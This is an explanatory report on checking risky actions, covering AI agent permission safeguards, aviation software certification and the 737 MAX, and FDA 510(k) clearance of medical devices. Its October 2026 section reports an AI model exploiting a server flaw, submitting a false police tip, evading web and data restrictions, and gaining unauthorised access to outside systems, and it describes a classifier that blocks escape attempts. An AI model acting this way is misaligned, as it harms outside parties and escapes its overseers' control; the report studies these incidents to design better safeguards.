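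There is good evidence that people who click through a long series of prompts catch very little. That evidence doesn't cover an expert who examines three important actions a day and will have to repair any damage. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it wrote in its earlier account of auto mode that the classifier does not replace careful human review for such changes. This advice is compatible with the study only if careful review is much better than what the testers did. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

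### Deleting records safely

A reviewer can do better with information about an action's effects. Suppose the library asks an agent to remove members whose cards expired more than five years ago. The agent requests permission to run this command on the live database:

```
DELETE FROM members
WHERE last_loan < '2021-12-05';
```

The command, which rates a seven on Anthropic's scale, would delete everyone whose last loan was before 5 December 2021, because the agent used the date of the last loan instead of the date the card expired. That would include people with valid cards who come in only to use the computers.

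A *preview* shows what an action would affect without performing it. Here, the database can look up the members that the command matches and group them by the date in the library's request:

| Members the command would delete | Number |
|---|---|
| Card expired more than five years ago | 412 |
| Card expired more recently | 600 |
| Card still valid | 1,138 |
| Total | 2,150 |

A librarian who cannot read the command can see that it would delete 1,738 people by mistake. The approval tool should produce this table from the request and the database. If the agent wrote its own preview, it might repeat the mistake in its command and report only that 2,150 inactive members were ready for deletion.

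A *trial run* performs the action where its effects will not last. Many databases let a program group commands into a *transaction*, whose effects stay provisional until the program confirms them. After the agent corrects the date, the tool starts a transaction, deletes the 412 members, counts everything that changed and cancels the transaction. The count shows that 5,900 loan records and the unpaid fines of 23 members would be deleted too, because the database deletes whatever belongs to a deleted member. A preview of the members table would not have shown this. The library keeps the 23 members who owe money, which leaves 389 to delete.

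Cancelling a transaction restores only the database. If the library's software emails each member whose account closes, a trial run could send 412 emails. Running the trial on a separate copy of the system avoids this if the copy cannot send real email.

The library can then make the action *reversible* by marking the 389 accounts as closed and deleting them 30 days later. If a member turns up with a renewed card in the second week, staff can restore the account. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. The library's prompt might read: "Close 389 accounts. You can restore them until 4 January." A backup offers further protection if the library has tested restoring it and the agent cannot delete it.

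*Permission limits* work even when the librarian isn't paying attention. The agent could be allowed to close members' accounts but not to delete them. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, would delete the closed accounts after 30 days. A cap of 500 members per request would have stopped the original command even if someone had approved it. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro have a fixed rule that forbids agents to run commands that delete a folder and everything inside it. The classifier makes its decisions within that limit.

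The action the system carries out also has to be the one the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research by Wang showing that the approved action and the executed action can differ. The librarian should therefore approve a fixed list of 389 membership numbers rather than a search that might return different people an hour later. Just before closing each account, the system can check that the member has not renewed since the approval.

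Finally, the database server should *record* each closure, who requested it and who approved it, in storage that the agent cannot alter. The agent's own summary cannot replace this record, because agents often leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. Auto mode's rules similarly block an agent from turning off logging or changing its own permissions.

Payments and messages need different versions of these measures. The library could cap each payment and hold it for a day, and keep outgoing messages in a queue for ten minutes. A message can't be undone once someone has read it. According to Vorwerck, Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

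### The October 2026 incidents

Records let a team check an agent's actions afterwards, but by then the harm may be done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal effect on the world.

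In one incident, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

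The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So the spam marking limited the damage, not Anthropic's later check. An apology in October could not have recovered any time a detective had spent on the tip.

A person who had to approve the form before the agent submitted it might have stopped the false tip, but a permission limit would have been simpler. An agent that can read webpages but not submit forms cannot send a false tip, so nobody has to judge whether a tip is false. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This limit is much broader, and it presumably makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

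Searching the records afterwards can also take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. A first search covered about 141,000 *transcripts*, records of what an agent did, and found three of the cases. The search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and it contained the fourth case, from January.

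Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. This is encouraging, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching each case would find all four about 6% of the time. But the searchers already knew what those cases looked like, and Claude may share some blind spots with the Claude models it was reviewing.

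Stopping an action before it runs avoids much of this work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends a legitimate task, which is acceptable when the action could harm outsiders and nobody could undo it.

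Reviewing a reversible action afterwards can be enough if the action can still be reversed at that point. The library can restore an account within 30 days of closing it. If it took 81 days to notice a mistake, as long as the Philadelphia police took to hear about the false tip, the records would have been gone for 51 days.

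## Aviation software certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators want evidence about flight software before an aircraft carries passengers, because a crash can't be undone. They approve the software without reading all of the code, after examining plans, requirements, test results and records of who checked what. Most of this material comes from the manufacturer seeking approval. Flying is very safe, but two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that had passed this process pushed their noses down.

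### How a regulator accepts flight software

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B, from 1992. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that the drafters kept the older standard's basic principles and wanted to update it "without raising the bar". Both versions list objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test, instead of telling manufacturers how to write code. The manufacturer has to supply evidence that it has met these objectives.

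The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers assess the whole system first and then assign each piece of software to one of five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
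| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | None that affects safety | 0 | 0 |

At the higher levels, engineers break each requirement down until it is detailed enough to code from. They record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. An auditor can then trace a requirement to its code and tests, or pick a line of code and check which requirement it implements. A line that implements no requirement is suspect even if it works.

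In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it. This guards against developers overlooking their own mistakes, but a second engineer who tests the code against a wrong requirement will still approve wrong code.

Regulators audit a sample of this material, usually at four stages: planning, development, testing and final approval. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes how an assessor examines a manufacturer's claims about its tests. The assessor reviews the plans, measuring tools, test cases and checklists, then the results and the manufacturer's explanations of any failures. The tutorial also shows how to work out by hand how thoroughly a set of tests covers a piece of code, so that the assessor does not have to trust the manufacturer's tool.

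The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also delegates some approvals to the manufacturer's employees, who judge their own company's product on the FAA's behalf.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

Tests of Level A software must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A *decision* is an expression in the code that comes out true or false, and its *conditions* are the separate true-or-false parts within it. The tests must show that changing each condition while the others stay the same can change the decision's outcome.

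Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is airborne (A) and is either flying too slowly (B) or pointing its nose too high (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, four tests are enough:

| Test | Airborne (A) | Too slow (B) | Nose too high (C) | Warning sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 010 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 100 | Yes | No | No | No |
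| 101 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 110 and 010 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 110 and 100 do the same for B, and tests 100 and 101 for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests.

MC/DC generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, whereas testing every combination requires 2 to the power *n*. Hayhurst and colleagues report that two decisions in the level A software of five airborne systems had 36 or more conditions. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 independent conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might require only 37 tests. But about 81% of the 20,256 decisions in those systems had a single condition, and for these MC/DC requires nothing beyond ordinary branch coverage.

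The four tests catch several likely mistakes in the warning. If a programmer writes "and" instead of "or", test 110 gives no warning and fails. If the programmer forgets to check that the aircraft is airborne, test 010 sets off the warning on the ground.

The four tests miss other errors. If the programmer makes the warning sound when *exactly one* of B and C is true, all four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But an aircraft that is both too slow and too nose-high gets no warning, even though it needs one most. The missing test is 111, which an engineer would think of by reading the requirement and asking what should happen when both problems occur.

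Even this partial assurance is expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many developers called the criterion difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant.

### Tests from requirements

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, then judge those tests by measuring how much of the code they run. If a line has not run, the engineers must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't exist. Any test they add must come from a requirement.

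A test written by looking at the line and finding a way to run it doesn't count, though it would be quicker to write. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official guidance on why. Such tests tend to take their expected answers from the code, and they can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. If the library's fines program has no code for the August waiver for schoolchildren, coverage can still reach 100% without revealing the omission.

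A wrong requirement is even harder to detect. Suppose the cockpit warning is required to use the nose angle from only one sensor. The code can meet that requirement, pass every test and achieve full MC/DC, but a damaged sensor will still set off the warning in normal flight. DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment of the whole system to catch this. That assessment also determines the software's level, so a mistake in it can leave the software with the wrong requirements and too few checks.

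### The limit of testing

The usual target for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is less than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a single critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

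Testing can't show that software meets this target. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of *r* times an hour. Its chance of running for *n* hours without failing is *e* to the power −*rn*. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, the clean run has to be so long that a program with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

So *n* failure-free hours show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The same rule gave the limits for a clean random audit, where *n* was the number of changes audited.

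| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About four months |
| One per million hours | 3 million | About 340 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | About 340,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the testing time, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

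Finding and fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough either, because the bugs that cause frequent errors turn up first and the rest cause errors only rarely. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experiments on six programs and estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

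Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by considering an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After the program runs for *t* hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without one. Testers would therefore need a billion failure-free hours to justify even odds that the program will last a billion more.

The manufacturer's record doesn't supply the missing evidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and there is no other reason to trust it, the same reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far greater than one in a billion. Combining a good record with a long test without failures helps only modestly.

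Any repair also weakens the evidence, because it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. The repaired program has to run for a long time again before the tests provide much evidence about it.

Regulators therefore accept flight software based on how its makers developed and checked it, rather than on a measured failure rate. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that DO-178B in effect required a very low failure rate, contained an admission that nobody could prove it, and then relied on a weaker method. Defenders of the standard use the same mathematics to argue that, if testing can't establish the rate, good practice is the best substitute available. The critics have the stronger case on one point, because after 20 years Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce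 failures, and the industry had made little effort to collect it.

By then, faster computers could simulate far more hours of testing. But with enough simulated hours, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the expected answers are right.

### MCAS and its safety assessment

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

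Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the aircraft's *angle of attack* was high. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if the angle gets too large.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed technical account of the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which wrote the report, was a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions. Its FAA members had played no part in certifying the aircraft.

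Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and a version of it already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. JATR's chair described the result as the evolution of a fairly benign system into a much more aggressive one. The safety analysis did not keep up:

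| Version of the software requirements | Content | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only | Yes |
| Revision D | Low speeds added during flight tests | None that JATR could find |
| Revision E, which the FAA certified | Later version of the low-speed design | None that JATR could find |

Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so its engineers saw no need to revise the safety analysis when they extended MCAS to low speeds. They also didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because Boeing had already used a version of it on a tanker.

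MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor. It did not compare several sensors and use the majority reading, and its authority was not limited enough to contain the effects of a false reading. Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Because that case already counted as catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody analysed the milder case of one sensor giving false readings, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

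### Assumptions about pilots

The safety case relied on pilots to correct a mistaken MCAS activation. Boeing assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would travel just over one degree, which pilots could easily overcome.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. JATR found no studies to support the figure. Three of those seconds date back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA experiment, practising airline pilots took much longer than this, even with faults they were expecting.

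A false angle-of-attack reading would also set off other alarms, which could distract a crew from the moving stabilizer. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a false reading came from earlier aircraft, and the company did not formally test them with MCAS added.

Boeing also concluded that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would undo each before the next. But if pilots undo only part of each movement, the movements add up. The FAA's (2021) list of safety issues with MCAS begins with the single sensor and the repeated commands.

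Some of the supporting figures were also easier to meet than they should have been. Boeing showed that the aircraft handled acceptably after the stabilizer had moved for three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second, although MCAS could move it a third faster. Boeing also had to show that an MCAS failure it classed as hazardous had a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. JATR thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

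### What the regulator saw

Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of those for the previous model, the 737 NG, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several. Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and kept important assumptions in internal documents. The certification plans did not mention the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Some FAA staff knew of MCAS, but JATR concluded that the agency's specialists would not have learned from the documents which sensor signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

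The FAA's rules for modified aircraft also drew attention away from the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had applied for approval of the MAX as a version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the *changed product rule*, a manufacturer only has to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the change affects, meet current requirements. The sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not alter how they worked, so they fell outside the review. But a false reading could do more harm on the MAX. It could still produce misleading warnings, as on the NG, and it could also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer.

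JATR recommended that reviews cover "areas affecting a change" as well as the areas it affects. Reviewing only the affected areas would not have been enough here, because the danger came from something the change depended on. JATR also wanted regulators to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

Delegation made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would notice. Boeing's unit that approved work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, with about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

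Most aviation authorities use delegation, and JATR accepted that delegation can be safe with enough oversight. But it found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, who also had to try to resolve problems inside their own unit before involving the FAA's experts. JATR believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It made this judgement in hindsight, but the judgement fits with how little the FAA's specialists could have learned from the documents.

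Much of this failure began with the evidence, before the FAA had to judge it. The FAA based its decision on documents that described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS and relied on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

### Disagreement over the certification system

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The staff spent 18 months investigating and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. The staff reply that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed.

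The Department of Transportation Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) is much more favourable. It calls the FAA's system effective and warns against dismantling the system or ending its use of delegation. The committee found that Boeing and the FAA followed the process. The FAA initially kept oversight of 58 of the 93 certification plans, and both Boeing and the FAA tested MCAS in flight.

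The committee's main evidence for the system is its safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US airlines fell from 80.9 in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an unusually bad year, and training, air traffic control and maintenance all contributed to the improvement. The 2019 rate, roughly six deaths among about a billion passengers, also excludes the 346 people killed in the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

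The committee also notes that MCAS extended a speed trim system that had flown safely for 200 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, if the older system had no dangerous failures in that time, its failure rate was probably below 15 per billion hours. That is strong evidence about the older system, though not enough to show a rate below one per billion. It shows little about MCAS, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way.

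The two reports contradict each other less than they seem to. A certification process can work well on average and still miss problems with one kind of change, and two crashes from one design don't show how often the process approves something dangerous. The Special Committee itself asked for more attention to how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft and to the combined effect of many changes over time.

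The committee also asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and all of them said no. They may be right, because a full review would have included the sensors but could have relied on the same outdated analysis and the same assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But the committee described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, and it consulted many people from the FAA and Boeing. The experts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the documents that JATR examined.

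Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But they also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's approval unit did not give its staff enough independence.

### Lessons for code review

The simplest lesson is that an approval should lapse when the approved work changes. Coding agents often revise their work after review, in response to a comment or a failed test. Many teams already cancel the approval and rerun the tests automatically when this happens. The MCAS case suggests that they should also reassess the risk, because a late revision can make a harmless change dangerous without failing any test.

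Reviewers should also ask what a change relies on. Suppose the library's system sometimes stores the wrong total for a borrower's unpaid fines. Until now, the total has appeared only on receipts, where a mistake is a nuisance. An agent then adds a rule that stops anyone who owes more than $20 from borrowing. The agent doesn't change the stored total, so it is in neither the diff nor the affected set, but existing errors in it can now turn borrowers away. The reviewer can catch this problem by asking where each input to the new rule comes from, how often it is wrong, and what happens when it is.

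The four-second assumption closely resembles one that teams make when people approve agents' actions. A team that lists "a person approves each command" as a safeguard assumes that the person will notice a dangerous one. The testers in Anthropic's permission study usually did not. JATR wanted manufacturers to justify the reaction time they assume for each kind of failure. Software teams can similarly test their assumption by planting a few requests that look dangerous but are harmless and counting how many their staff catch.

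DO-178C's practice of writing tests from requirements before measuring coverage is also useful for checking an agent's work. An agent told to raise coverage will usually read the code and write tests that run it, which DO-178C rejects. A team can ask the agent to name the requirement behind each new test and to report any line that no requirement explains. This takes little effort and gives the reviewer a short list of places where the agent may have added something nobody asked for.

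Other parts of aviation practice don't suit most other software. The FAA took five years to certify the MAX, whereas a coding agent may submit several changes in a morning. Detailed tracing of requirements is practical in aviation because an aircraft's requirements change slowly. In a young company, people often find out what they want by trying a version and changing it, so detailed requirements would soon be out of date. Following DO-178C in full would make sense for very little ordinary software, but sorting software by the harm it can do is useful almost everywhere.

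Most software doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and testing works well for modest targets. A shop that wants to show that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong needs about 3,000 correct refunds in a row, which might take a few weeks. It can also restore the old program within minutes if something goes wrong, which an airline can't do mid-flight.

Each change to the refund code restarts the shop's count. If agents change that code every day, the shop may never collect 3,000 refunds from one version. Comparing how the versions behave could preserve some of the old evidence, but then the shop has to trust the comparison as well.

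New aircraft designs are too rare for anyone to measure directly how often certification approves a dangerous one, but a company that merges thousands of code changes a week can use random audits to measure how often it accepts bad ones.

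## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones

New medical devices, unlike new aircraft designs, are common enough for researchers to count how often approved ones go wrong. Most enter the US market through a route called *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. According to Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, more than 3,000 devices a year take this route. The older device, called the *predicate device*, serves much the same purpose as the old version of a program in a behaviour comparison.

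### Clearance and approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes the steps:

1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate. Almost any device legally on the market will do, including one that got there through 510(k) itself or was on sale before the current law took effect in May 1976.
2. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use.
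3. If their technology differs, the FDA checks that the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's data on whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data may come from laboratory measurements, software tests or clinical studies.
5. If the data are good enough, the FDA finds the devices *substantially equivalent* and clears the new one for sale, usually within 90 days. It does not normally inspect the factory first.

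Suppose a company sells a pump that delivers medicine into a vein, and its next model has a larger battery. The company may not have to test the new pump on patients if it can show that both pumps have the same use, that the battery raises only familiar questions such as overheating, and that the new pump delivers medicine as steadily as the old one in the laboratory.

The riskiest devices, such as those that keep people alive, generally need *premarket approval* instead. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the manufacturer must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective, and applications usually include both laboratory and clinical studies. This evidence can't rely on comparison with a predicate. Few devices go through this process. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* gives an older estimate that about 98% of the devices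 needing review before sale take the 510(k) route.

FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* argues that stricter review of lower-risk devices would delay useful products and take staff away from reviewing riskier devices. It adds that the average 510(k) submission now exceeds 1,000 pages, more than twice its length in 2009. But a thorough comparison with a predicate is reassuring only if the predicate is safe.

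### Chains of predicates

Most predicates have predicates of their own. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of 77 meshes (sheets of material surgeons use to support weak tissue) cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with known predicates, 52 could be traced to products sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove their devices were safe.

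Twelve of the 74 meshes (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers later recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Those three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. The 12 newer meshes did not necessarily have the same flaws, since a manufacturer may change the faulty part.

Small differences can also add up along a chain, because each device can be close to its predicate even when the last is far from the first. Suppose the laboratory tests cannot detect a loss of strength smaller than 5%. Each new mesh could then be almost 5% weaker than its predicate and still pass. If *e* is the largest loss that the tests miss, a mesh after *n* generations may have as little as (1 − *e*)^*n* of the original strength, which is about 70% for seven generations and a 5% loss.

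This is the worst case. Differences between meshes would partly cancel out unless they tended in the same direction, for example if manufacturers kept making meshes lighter. Comparing the seventh mesh directly with the first would reveal the loss, but the 510(k) route does not require that comparison.

Researchers call this gradual departure from the original device *predicate creep*. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for it in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including those for surgical gauze and operating tables. A change of category is only a sign that the technology or its use may have changed substantially, but categories are much quicker to check than the technical details of 50 devices.

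Manufacturers can also combine features from several predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite research on the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features from different devices. Each of those devices had seemed safe, so the implant went on sale without clinical testing of the combination. The manufacturer later had to recall it because it shed particles.

### Recalled predicates

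In a *recall*, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Class I recalls, the most serious, are for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death, while Class II recalls are for more moderate risks. In January 2023, the medical journal *JAMA* published two studies of whether devices based on recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves.

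*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall. The share for all 156 could be from 36% to 54%, depending on the predicates of the other 29.

Recalled predicates might be just as common among devices that were never recalled, so the researchers also compared devices based on recalled predicates with matched devices based on other predicates. Those with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

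Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied a much larger group, the 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. About 11% had a Class I or Class II recall. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* reports that devices citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices citing none. Devices with several predicates and devices with newer predicates were also recalled more often. Everhart's team suggests that there has been less time for faults in newer predicates to appear.

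Manufacturers do not have to tell the FDA when a predicate is under recall. Everhart thinks they should explain why the new device does not share the predicate's problem. This would be a small burden and would prompt reviewers to check for that fault.

Banning recalled predicates would prevent fewer recalls than one might expect from these ratios. Schmitt reports that only 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices in the larger study cited a predicate that was under recall, so a ban would have kept at most that share off the market. A ban might prevent a larger share of Class I recalls, since recalled predicates were much more common in the study of those recalls.

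### The limits of recall data

Eric Henry, who advises manufacturers at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that people should not read the two studies as an indictment of the 510(k) route. A company may recall a device because of a later change or an unforeseen event, so the device may have been a sound predicate when another manufacturer cited it. Many recalls are also corrections that make the device safe again.

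Devices based on recalled predicates did much worse than similar devices, which would not be expected if recalls came only from unrelated later events. Henry is right that reviewers cannot consider a recall that has not happened yet, but that does not explain the difference.

There are other explanations besides inherited faults. A ventilator's predicate is usually another ventilator, and a fault in either can kill a patient, so both are more likely than two thermometers to have Class I recalls. Matching similar devices reduces this problem but cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. Manufacturers may also look harder for a fault after a similar device is recalled, which would increase recalls while making patients safer.

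Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, show how misleading recall rates can be:

| Route to market | Any recall within nine years | Class I recall within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Premarket approval | 32.0% | 5.8% |

The FDA reserves premarket approval for devices whose failures are especially dangerous, which is a more plausible explanation for these figures than stricter review making devices worse. Selection works in favor of Meta's automated code reviewer, because it handles changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents.

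If the ratio of 6.4 applied to the table's 0.9% rate for 510(k) devices, about 6% of devices with recalled predicates would have a Class I recall within nine years. A recalled predicate is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a device, but it is not enough to assume that the device is dangerous.

In its defence, the FDA says that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices have a Class I or Class II recall in any year. This is compatible with the nine-year figure, because a risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 13% over nine years. The agency has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, most of them since 2012.

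### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all medical devices that use AI have been cleared through the 510(k) route, which does not require testing on patients before sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 of them and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Still, only 3.4% of the AI-enabled devices had any recall in their first year.

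Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch too early. Public companies' devices may also have more users, which would make it more likely that someone discovers a fault.

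*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. Half of those recalls came within 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

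Before adjustment, devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of devices with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the rate was 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so the missing information may make no difference. Their statistical method deliberately shrinks weak effects, which may explain some of the drop. Software sold as part of a physical device had a much clearer association with recalls, at 4.45 times the rate for software sold alone.

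Both studies draw on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and cover many of the same products, so neither independently confirms the other. Together they give some reason to think that devices without clinical studies are recalled more often, but they do not show that clinical studies would have prevented the recalls.

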